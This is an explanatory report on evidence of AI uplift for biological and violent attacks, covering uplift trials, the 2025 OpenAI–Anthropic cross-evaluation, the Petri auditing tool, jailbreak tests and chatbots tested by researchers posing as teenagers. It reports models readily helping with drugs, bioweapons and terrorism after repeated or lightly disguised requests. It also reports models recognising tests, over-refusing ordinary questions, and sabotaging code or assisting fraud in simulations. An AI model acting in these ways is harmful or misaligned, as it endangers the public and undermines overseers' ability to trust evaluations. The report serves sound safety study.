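In its September 2025 reply to sceptics, *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?*, Anthropic conceded that written trials are imperfect proxies and described a small laboratory pilot from 2024. Eight people followed basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic found no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, even those without Claude. It took this as a hint that hands-on skill may be less of a barrier than sceptics believe. The evidence is weak because the pilot had only eight participants and used simple procedures. A task that people can do without help also leaves a model little room to improve their results. Two larger human trials followed in 2026.

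Anthropic also contrasted its result with RAND's and attributed the difference to two years of progress in the models. That progress probably explains part of the difference, but the trials also differed in design. Only RAND's teams had to work around refusals. RAND also gave its teams of researchers seven weeks, while Anthropic gave its participants at most two days, which may have put those without a model at a greater disadvantage.

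Brent and McKelvey (2025) thought the danger was clearer than Anthropic did. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, another RAND publication, they argued that existing models could already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon. Ho and Berg did not find strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make such weapons, but they agreed that nobody could rule it out and considered Anthropic's decision largely justified.

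The test results were only part of the reason Claude Opus 4 received stronger protections. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had resolved to give its next top model these protections whether or not it had found them necessary, because it wanted them ready before they were needed and wanted practice in running them. Perrigo, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, described the release as the first real test of the company's scaling policy. Anthropic had already prepared the safeguards by the time the results came in, so this was an easier test than if a model had crossed a threshold before its protections were ready.

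### OpenAI's precautionary ratings

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, when it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. The agent could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for its user. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) rates it High for biological and chemical risk, but states that OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that the agent met the definition of High.

Results on the question sets were mixed. The agent scored no higher than earlier models on virology troubleshooting. It did better than OpenAI's other models on a test of correcting laboratory procedures, but worse than the median human expert.

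Outside specialists found more cause for concern. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the agent ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, whereas OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. OpenAI also asked seven experts to spend three to five hours each with a helpful-only version of the agent. They saw potential for significant uplift, especially for graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. They thought a beginner would still need practical skills, and that some of the agent's mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

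These findings fall short of the High definition, which concerns novices. OpenAI based its decision on the trend across its models. Its previous models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and it reasoned that a series of small improvements could bring a model to High even if no single one looked important. This reasoning guards against a real mistake, because a company that compares each model only with the one before might never see a step large enough to act on. However, it does not identify which step reaches High, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether OpenAI acted early, late or at the right time. Anthropic did not explain where its figure of 2.8 came from, but readers could at least compare a result with it.

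OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning version the same rating in August, with the same explanation. When ChatGPT agent came out, OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak had defended the approach in a public post, writing that it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without comprehensive protections (quoted in Fortune, 2025). *Risky Business*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, also supports the approach, presenting the rating as an example for other developers because OpenAI did not wait for definitive evidence.

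A precautionary rating protects people only if its safeguards are in place. *ChatGPT Agent: evals and safeguards*, a critique of OpenAI's release, objected that the company had not said whether it had implemented the security controls that a High rating requires. It added that the standard for those controls was so vague that an outsider could hardly have disproved a claim to have met it.

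## OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models, 2025

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released, and both published their results on 27 August. The tests covered whether the models would agree to help with harmful requests, along with other behaviour such as flattery and deception. Anthropic's uplift trial had measured what people could do with Claude Opus 4 after the company removed its safeguards, so it did not show whether the version customers use would agree to help them.

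Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The Claude models can answer with or without this reasoning, and OpenAI usually left it on. Anthropic did not test o3-pro because, according to VentureBeat, it did not work with the programming interface (API) that Anthropic's tools support best.

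In *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*, OpenAI (2025) explains that both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models to keep them from interfering with the tests. The results are therefore mainly about the safeguards built into the models, not the models' full abilities or the finished products.

### A simulated user with harmful aims

Anthropic had Claude play the user. Its automated testers, called auditors, generated thousands of conversations with the models, many of them long. They also carried out 50 open-ended investigations of each model, lasting about 100 turns apiece. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a public tool for tests of this kind, which works as follows:

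1. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, such as a user who wants help with something harmful.
2. The auditor makes a plan, sets up the background and opens the conversation.
3. The auditor reads each reply and decides what to write next. It can also return to an earlier point and try a different approach.
4. Another model, the judge, scores the whole conversation on several scales, one of which is cooperation with harmful requests.
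5. Researchers read the conversations that the judge found most worrying.

Unlike a fixed list of requests, the auditor can respond to a refusal as a real person would and find out what happens after a model agrees to help.

According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests*, the model in Anthropic's misuse tests had a system prompt that encouraged it to comply with the simulated users. A system prompt is the standing instruction that a business gives a model when building it into a product. An ordinary ChatGPT user would not have had such a prompt, but a programmer with API access can write one.

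GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated with misuse much more readily than o3, Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4, according to an online summary of Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. The first three models gave detailed help with requests about drugs, biological weapons and terrorist attacks. A direct request was often enough, and when it wasn't, repeating it or adding a thin pretext often worked. Once GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had started to help, they generally continued. Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3. Opus 4 was more resistant than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 but also sometimes cooperated.

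The headline of the Guardian's *ChatGPT offered bomb recipes and hacking tips during safety tests* (2025) attributes the behaviour to ChatGPT, although the article explains that extra filters apply in public use. Anthropic also said that many of the routes to misuse it studied might not work in practice if there were safeguards outside the model. This limits the finding, but it still matters because if the model rarely refuses, a single filter failure can let a harmful answer through.

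Anthropic wanted to learn what the models would try to do, not whether their answers would have worked or how likely anyone was to succeed. The misuse scores therefore do not measure uplift.

### OpenAI's tests of Claude

OpenAI's closest equivalent was a jailbreak test called StrongREJECT. It used 60 questions on subjects that OpenAI's policies prohibit, each in about 20 altered forms, for roughly 1,200 attempts per model. The questions covered many subjects, including racism and fraud, so the result is not specific to weapons.

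An automated grader scored how harmful each answer was, and OpenAI reported the average safety of the worst 10%, which is a stricter measure than the overall average. For example, if a model gets a perfect safety score of 1 on 18 of 20 attempts and scores 0.6 and 0.4 on the other two, its overall average is 0.95, but its average on the worst 10% is 0.5.

On this measure o3 and o4-mini scored slightly higher than the Claude models. OpenAI then read a large selection of the apparent failures and concluded that the grader had caused most of the difference. The grader tended to mark an answer as harmful when the model had declined indirectly or steered the user towards something legitimate. These mistakes affected every model but were more common with Claude. OpenAI was moving its models towards safe completions at the time, so a grader that recognised only blunt refusals would have become a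 problem for its own tests too.

The grader's errors explained only some of the results. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were clearly easier to jailbreak than the reasoning models. Both Claude models gave harmful answers to a few questions that OpenAI had not altered. In other cases Claude gave no harmful help, apparently only because it did not understand the question.

| Model | Anthropic's simulated misuse | OpenAI's jailbreak questions |
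|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | Much more willing to help | Clearly weaker |
| o4-mini | Much more willing to help | Strong |
| o3 | Cautious | Strong |
| Claude Opus 4 | More resistant than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, with lapses | Strong, after allowing for grader errors |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | About as cautious as o3 | Strong, after allowing for grader errors |

The two companies' tests gave conflicting results for o4-mini, which did well on OpenAI's and badly on Anthropic's. VentureBeat and other outlets reported that reasoning models resist jailbreaks. That was true in OpenAI's test, but a reader could easily conclude that o4-mini was safe from misuse. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the tests pressured the model in different ways. OpenAI altered single questions, while Anthropic's auditor could continue the conversation under instructions that favoured compliance.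 A model may be good at spotting disguised requests but still give in when the setting seems to permit it.

OpenAI also reported that the Claude models refused up to 70% of the time on some tests of factual accuracy, in which it asked obscure questions and did not let the models search the web. Claude often declined because it was uncertain of the answer, not because the questions were harmful. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models but also made more false statements, so which model's approach is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

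On sensitive requests, by contrast, o3 had the highest rate of inappropriate refusals in Anthropic's tests, at about 4% of extreme edge cases, while Sonnet 4's rate was below 1%. A single refusal rate for a model is therefore not very informative without a description of the requests.

### GPT-5 and the models after it

OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August, after the testing but before the results were published. In its reply to Anthropic's findings, OpenAI said that GPT-5 was substantially better at resisting misuse, partly because of its training in safe completions. The exchange had not included GPT-5, so at that point readers had to rely on OpenAI's own claim.

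Anthropic's later tests mostly support the claim. Its first Petri results, published in October 2025, covered 14 models and 111 scenarios. GPT-5 scored about 0.15 for "misaligned behavior", where lower is better, and GPT-4o scored above 0.4. But this score combines many kinds of bad behaviour, so it isn't direct evidence of how readily the models help with attacks.

In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditors, one built on Claude and one on GPT-5.1, each ran 181 scenarios on every model. Judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then scored all 362 conversations per model, for 1,086 scores on each scale. Anthropic found that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 rarely cooperated with misuse. Earlier generations much more often gave answers that could help someone make harmful drugs or plan a terrorist attack.

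These scenarios were similar to those in the 2025 tests but did not repeat them exactly. The scores are also better for ranking models than for estimating how often one gives harmful help, because they depend on the mix of scenarios, which Anthropic acknowledges is largely arbitrary. For example, a model that helps in half of the misuse scenarios and in no others would help in 10% of conversations if 20 of 100 scenarios involved misuse, and in 30% if 60 did.

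Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a more serious difficulty. OpenAI saw signs of it in both o3 and Opus 4 when it tested them for deception during the exchange. If newer models are better at recognising a test, some of their improvement could be limited to tests. Anthropic tried to reduce the problem by making its scenarios more realistic. This cut the rate at which Claude models remarked on being tested by a median of 47%. Bad behaviour stayed at about the same level in most of the models Anthropic tested, which suggests that recognition was not the main reason for the good scores. But roughly half the remarks remained, and a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

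Researchers at Anthropic still test rivals' models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes models from several developers sabotaging code and assisting fraud in simulations. Its case studies are about models misbehaving while working as agents, so they add little evidence on whether a model would help a user plan an attack.

### Testing by a competitor

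Developers train and test their models against failures they already know about, which can be part of why a model does well on its maker's tests. A competitor's tests use different prompts. Anthropic said no single research team could explore all the useful scenarios alone, and OpenAI found some of Anthropic's more unusual scenarios valuable because they lay outside the areas it normally tests.

A competitor also has no stake in a good score, though it might prefer a bad one. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude models to score the 2025 conversations, which could have favoured Claude. But the results don't look like an attempt to embarrass a rival. Anthropic rated o3 as better behaved than its own Opus 4 on most measures, and OpenAI corrected grader errors that had counted against Claude. Findings that go against a tester's commercial interest deserve extra trust. Anthropic has since handed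 Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that other companies will see its results as neutral.

Unfamiliar settings are harder to correct for. Anthropic's test software did not follow OpenAI's recommended practice for its API, which may have put the reasoning models at a disadvantage. OpenAI disadvantaged its own models in a harmless test that asked each model to act as a maths tutor without giving away the answer, because it left out a type of instruction that its models support and Claude lacks. When OpenAI restored it, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1's score rose to more than 0.75. The fairest comparison between two models may therefore use settings that neither model's customers would use.

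OpenAI's tests of conflicting instructions replayed conversations in which human testers had already defeated particular OpenAI models. OpenAI expected Claude to do well because the testers had been looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A model's good score on old attacks against a rival's models may only mean that nobody has yet looked for its own weaknesses.

Each company also judged harm by its own standards. OpenAI chose its forbidden questions to match its own policies. One Claude answer that OpenAI published as a failure was about the history of racial discrimination, a subject that schools teach. The companies would probably disagree much less about a request to plan a massacre, so their different standards matter more for an overall misuse score than for the results on attack-related requests.

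Both companies tested models that were already public, so the exchange could not affect any release decision. Journalists and campaigners also test public products, usually with the filters in place. Some independent specialists get access to models before release.

Cooperation between rivals also depends on goodwill. The month the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools over an alleged breach of its terms of service, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that in 2026 the companies and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other again. According to a summary of that report by the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), the proposed terms would have given each side API access to the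 other's released models, but not to unreleased ones, and neither would have kept the other's data.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the deal reached the contracts stage and then collapsed. The 2025 exchange was voluntary, and both companies published results that were unflattering to their own models, so Ehsan goes too far in seeing the collapse as a trap that no voluntary safety agreement can escape. But there has been no second exchange, and the first may have been a one-off. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that both companies were meanwhile expanding their work with outside evaluators, but that questions remained about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science.

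## Two human trials of 2026 with different answers

A model that agrees to help an attacker may still be of little use, and the most direct way to test this is to watch people work with it. Two experiments published in February 2026 did so with beginners in biology. In one, people with models answered difficult questions far more accurately than people with only the internet. In the other, people with models were no more likely to finish a series of laboratory tasks.

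### Questions answered at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of tasks that can be done at a computer ("in silico"). Ten, with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only ordinary web search. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer coding tasks, typically one each, either with or without models.

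Most multiple-choice questions had a time limit of 90 minutes, and the longest task allowed 13 hours. Participants with access to models could consult several at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Opus 4 came out halfway through the study, and only 11% of participants used it.

Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The figure is a ratio of odds, which compare right answers with wrong ones rather than with all answers. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase of 12 percentage points, or a factor of about 3.4. The odds of a right answer were roughly 5 to 95 without models and 17 to 83 with them, a ratio of about 3.9, which is close to the published figure given rounding. From a starting accuracy of 5%, the ends of the interval correspond to accuracies of about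 12% and 27%.

The critique *Novice Uplift?* objects that the multiplier is unimpressive given these low base rates. That is fair for the average, but results differed widely between the sets. Scores rose from 5.1% to 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test and from 10.4% to 41.3% on a test about practical work with human pathogens. The marking was also strict, since participants scored only if they picked out every correct statement in a list. When Zhang and colleagues gave credit for partly correct answers on sets of this kind, the people with models still did better.

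Expert scores were available for four of the sets, and the novices with models beat the experts on three. The novices scored 27.7% against 22.2% in virology and 41.3% against 31.0% on human pathogens, but only 25.3% against 32.5% on a test of molecular biology. They had up to 90 minutes per question and the experts only 15 to 30, so the comparison shows that novices with a model can outscore experts on an exam when the novices have more time.

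Models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On the molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2% and the novices 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, the public benchmark of laboratory knowledge that Anthropic also used, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of very hard questions, on which the novices scored 27.8% and the best model alone 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the novices trusted the models too little. Most novices (83.1%) tried to check the models' answers, and a beginner who checks a correct answer may well end up rejecting it.

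The models made no clear difference on one set, a long virology exercise in which people without models scored 58.2% and people with them scored 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they gave everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody needed a model to find it. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes the result hard to interpret.

The study has some weaknesses that its main interval doesn't reflect. Ten people answered all the written and multiple-choice questions, which made up six of the eight sets. Each worked under both conditions, which helps, but ten people is a small sample for a claim about novices in general. Some participants also had experience testing models or writing prompts, so they may have been better at using the models than most beginners.

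Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the participants with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past the safeguards, and they conclude that current safeguards hardly hinder misuse. That conclusion goes further than their evidence. They used software, including language models, to search participants' written comments for signs of difficulty, but participants whose exam question never triggered a refusal would have had no such difficulty to report.

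### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with their safety filters switched off. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

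Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours. Their five tasks together simulated the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers chose low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate so that nobody produced anything dangerous. They told participants what to achieve but not how, and gave no training apart from a safety course and a four-hour introduction to language models. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

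The trial was pre-registered, meaning that the researchers recorded their main outcome publicly before participants began. This stops a researcher from choosing whichever result looks best afterwards. The chosen outcome was completion of all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The completion rates below combine that result with the task-by-task figures in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

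| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (main outcome) | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring small volumes | 78% | 82% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |

Five people without models and four with them completed the core tasks, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.759).

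None of the differences on single tasks was statistically significant either, though the difference in growing cells came close (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded at growing cells, against 62.5% of those without (p = 0.025). This result is only suggestive, because Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks, and excluding people based on their attendance after random assignment can make the groups less comparable.

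People with models also succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate than the group without them on 21 of those steps.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a Bayesian analysis, which starts from a prior assumption about the size of an effect and updates it with the data. They used a mild prior and let the results on each task inform the estimates for the others. For a typical task of this sort, they estimated that the success rate with models was 1.42 times the rate without them, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the assumptions are sound, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range, and about an 85% probability that the models helped at least a little.

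For the three core tasks together, the same analysis gave a ratio of 1.32, although the raw ratio was 0.79. The estimate rose above 1 because the analysis drew on the tasks where many more people succeeded. This is a sensible way to use scarce data, but the result depends on how similar the tasks are. Hong and colleagues also chose the analysis after the fact, so it is weaker evidence than the outcome they had fixed beforehand.

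### What a null result permits

Nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks, so the comparison between the groups is fragile. If two more people in the group with models had finished, that group would have been ahead, at 7.8% to 6.6%.

Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of people would finish without models and 40.4% with them, which would have given a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Completion rates were far lower than that. At those rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of producing a significant result if models doubled the odds of success, and about a 75% chance if they tripled the odds.

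So the result doesn't show that the models gave no uplift. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which covers both serious hindrance and considerable help. Anthropic's cut-off of 2.8 for Claude Opus 4, just above this range, can't serve as a standard for finished laboratory work because it applied to a ratio of scores for written plans.

The result counts strongly against a very large effect. Four successes among 77 people give a 95% range of roughly 2% to 13% for the success rate with models. The 40% in the researchers' plan is far outside that range. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed outside forecasters before the results were known: 30 people with a record of accurate forecasts, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Most of their predictions for the success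 rate with models were also far outside the range. The median guess was 12% without models and 27% with them. The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%.

Parry and colleagues also asked about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small revision seems about right, because the trial made large uplift from the models of 2025 unlikely but had little power to detect smaller uplift.

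### Why the answers differ

Both studies used much the same models, so the models' age can't explain why the results differ. But their age does limit what either study shows about the models of late 2026. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial, noted in an essay published by METR (2026) that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running.

A more obvious explanation is that laboratory work requires practical skills that on-screen work does not, such as handling samples cleanly and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. These skills are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* made the related point that benchmarks built from charts and images selected for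 scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday experiments.

But the results don't fit this explanation very well. Growing cells depends heavily on hands-on technique, yet more than half the participants without a model managed it, and models seemed to help most with this task. Assembling DNA starts with a design problem that a person can solve entirely on a computer, yet participants with models did slightly worse on that task.

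The two studies also counted different things. Zhang and colleagues scored each question separately, so a model that helped with some of them raised the average. Hong and colleagues counted only people who completed every step. Suppose a project has two steps, and unaided people succeed at the first half the time and at the second 2% of the time. About 1% will finish. A model that makes the first step certain doubles that to 2%, but a trial with 77 people in each group would almost certainly not detect the difference.

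The user's skill may also matter. In the laboratory trial, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded an image, though a photograph of a failing experiment may be the quickest way to get useful advice. Heavy users of the models did no better at growing cells than light users. Beginners may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer. The novices in the computer study also fell short of what the models could do alone, but they could submit a model's answer unchanged, whereas participants in the laboratory trial had to carry out the experiments themselves.

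### Wrong advice or clumsy hands

In November 2026, a closer look at the laboratory records changed the interpretation of the results. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers from SecureBio and RAND reread participants' conversations with the models and compared them with the participants' notebooks. The researchers concentrated on the DNA task because part of it was pure computation, which a model should have been good at.

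The original analysis recorded 56 people with access to models as requesting the right materials, of whom only 12 succeeded. This 21% success rate made practical skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several options, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues recounted based on what people used in their final attempt. Only 29 had both the right materials and a suitable method, which raises the success rate to 41% (12 of 29).

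Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' own mistakes may account for part of the low uplift. This is persuasive for the DNA task, but the 41% probably overestimates how many people could have done the practical work, because those who made the right choices may also have been the more careful workers. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that some of the others might have failed at the bench even with correct advice.

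If bad advice from the models was the obstacle, it may already be gone, whereas better models would only slowly make up for poor manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope better with poorly worded questions, and they expect that future trials could find greater uplift. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected much less change. Their median prediction was that 7% of people with models would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They had seen the trial's results but not the reanalysis, so their figures may be too low.

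Repeating the trial with current models would be the best way to settle this. In the essay for METR, Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on every release. He compares the Active Site trial's cost of $1.9 million with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. He considers staff a bigger obstacle than money, since the trial took four people more than a year of concentrated work.

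Righetti's plan depends on a developer being able to tighten its safeguards if a trial later finds a problem. He acknowledges that this fails for irreversible releases. The plan would also leave open how much models help trained scientists. He thinks trials with experts are necessary but much more difficult, because experts are hard to recruit and success in original research is hard to define.

### A rule fixed in advance

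Even with better trials, developers would still have to decide how much uplift is too much. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues proposed a rule for this in July 2026, in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. Most of them worked at Amazon, and the rest at the consultancy Nemesys Insights.

They complain that studies define a novice differently, cover different stages of an attack, use different baselines and scoring, and often set no threshold beforehand, so nobody can compare the results. They accept comparing average scores, and their own rule does so. Their complaint is slightly too broad. For example, they say OpenAI's 2024 study lacked a control group, but it had one, and they list it elsewhere in the same paper as a randomised trial.

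Under the rule, experts score plans on several scales, such as accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success. Uplift on a scale counts as "material" if

(average score with the model − average score without it) ÷ range of the scale ≥ 0.10

and if the difference is also statistically significant at the 5% level after a correction for multiple comparisons. On a scale from 0 to 10, a rise from 4.0 to 5.2 is large enough, because 1.2 ÷ 10 = 0.12. A rise from 4.0 to 4.8 is not, however many people take part.

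The model must pass two comparisons. The first measures what Gupta and colleagues call generative uplift, by comparing people who write a plan from scratch with the model to people who do so without it. The second measures what they call revisionist uplift, by comparing plans that people wrote without the model to the same people's revisions after using it the next day.

Requiring a difference to be both large enough and statistically significant is an improvement because it prevents alarms over trivial differences in huge trials and flukes in tiny ones. Gupta and colleagues designed the rule for written plans, but the February trials show how the two conditions work. The gain of about 12 points in the computer study would meet both. In the laboratory trial, the gain of 13.5 points in growing cells would be large enough but not significant.

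Gupta and colleagues applied the rule to an unreleased model in a trial with 527 non-experts, who planned imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved the model. Only the radiological plans showed material uplift, and when comparing the result with earlier studies, Gupta and colleagues describe it as "slightly above" the threshold. In their main account of the result, they emphasise plans written from scratch and say little about the revised ones, although the rule requires a gain in both.

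The quality of the model's instructions was a poor guide to uplift. Experts rated 69% of the chemical plans written with the model as showing expert-level instruction, compared with 68% of the radiological plans, yet the chemical plans showed no material uplift. The novices in the computer study had likewise achieved less than their models were capable of.

The rule counts a gain as material only if it is at least 10% of the scale, which is very hard to achieve where success is rare. Technical experts gave the biological plans written with the model an average 7% chance of delivering a weapon. Even if the plans written without it had scored zero, the gain of 7 points would have been too small to count. The rule is least sensitive on this measure, which is the closest to actual harm, though the biological plans could still have met the threshold on another scale, such as accuracy.

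Some of any improvement in the revised plans may have come from extra time rather than the model, because people had four more hours to work on them and no group revised its plans without the model. Requiring a gain in both comparisons makes it less likely that the extra time alone will cause a false alarm, but a model that helped people only to start a plan, or only to improve one, would pass as safe.

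Gupta and colleagues added a test of reliability, with cut-offs based on how often known plots of each kind had succeeded. Past radiological plots rarely released any material, so the radiological cut-off is only a 7% chance of delivery, compared with 26% for biological plots. The biological plans fell well short of their own cut-offs but would have just met the radiological ones. The test also covers only plans written with the model, so it can't measure whether the model improved them.

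Before wider release, Amazon trained the model against the weaknesses the study had found and updated its content filters. Gupta and colleagues report that the model then stayed below every threshold in a retest, but they give no scores from it. They also don't separate the effect of the training from that of the filters, so readers can't tell how much protection would remain if someone got past the filters.

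## Chatbots asked to help plan shootings and bombings

The real attacks that investigators, lawyers and journalists have linked to chatbots involved guns, knives and explosives, which no capability threshold covers. The uplift trials by RAND, OpenAI, Anthropic, Active Site and Amazon also did not cover such attacks. Evidence about whether chatbots help with them comes from refusal evaluations, outsiders who posed as attackers, and the attacks themselves.

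### Three attacks

Mother Jones (2026) lists several attacks by people who allegedly used ChatGPT to fixate on grievances and plan violence. In January 2025, a 37-year-old military veteran blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas, killing only himself. Later that year, a shooting at Florida State University killed two people and wounded six. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people and then herself. The list also includes a stabbing at a school in Finland.

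It is unclear what part ChatGPT played in these attacks. In the Florida case, chat logs obtained by Mother Jones show that the defendant, who is awaiting trial, asked ChatGPT about his gun less than three minutes before the shooting began. Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI after reviewing the logs, according to Ars Technica's *Florida probes ChatGPT role in mass shooting* (2026). Victims' families are also suing the company, alleging that ChatGPT gave the attacker detailed advice on weapons, timing and getting media attention, according to a summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Aided Florida Mass Shooter* (2026). OpenAI denies wrongdoing and says that it identified the account after the attack and passed the information to the police.

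In June 2025, before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI's automated review system flagged a user who had been describing scenarios involving gun violence. An earlier investigation by Mother Jones (2026) recounts that staff debated whether to tell the police, but company leaders decided that the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk. After the shooting, OpenAI confirmed that it had banned the account and had not referred the user to the police, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

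Victims and their families allege in lawsuits that OpenAI knew the user was planning the attack and that she used ChatGPT to plan it. The established facts don't settle either claim. Her long conversations about gun violence eight months before the attack were a warning sign, but they don't necessarily show that she was planning it. The day after the shooting, police still did not know the motive (Fortune, 2026).

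OpenAI's systems detected the Tumbler Ridge user. Any failure by the company was in deciding what to do next, which tests of a model's refusals cannot measure.

### Ten products and a supposed teenager

In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online harm, published the results of a test it ran with CNN. In November and December 2025, researchers posing as 13-year-old boys created accounts on ten chatbot products. They tested 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*.

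The prompts included clues to the supposed user's motives, such as racist remarks, antisemitic ideas or the vocabulary of "incels", men who resent women for their own lack of sexual relationships. These clues were reason to treat later questions with suspicion. The researchers measured how often each chatbot helped, refused or tried to discourage the user. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarised the results.

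| Product | Result |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | Helped in 100% of responses |
| Meta AI | Helped in 97% of responses |
| ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek, Character.AI, Replika | Helped in more than half of responses |
| Snapchat My AI | Refused in more than half of responses |
| Claude | Refused in more than half of responses and discouraged the user in 76% |

CCDH tested finished products, so its results reflect any filters as well as the models' training. They show how those products would have responded to a teenager at the end of 2025. But they measure willingness to help, not uplift.

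The gap between Perplexity and Claude, the worst and best products, is too large for any plausible margin of error to explain. The finding that eight of the ten products helped is less certain, because it depends on which side of 50% each product fell. If each product's score came from 18 independent scenarios, a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about 23 percentage points either way. CCDH must have scored more than 18 responses, since Meta AI's 97% can't be a fraction of 18, but responses to the same scenario are likely to be similar and so add less information than new scenarios would. A product at 55% might therefore be no worse than one at 45%.

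Companies replied that their newer models were better. That may well be true, but checking it requires giving the newer models the same prompts and scoring the answers in the same way. Without a repeat test, readers have independent results only for the earlier versions and must rely on the companies' assurances about the newer ones.

### One reporter's conversation

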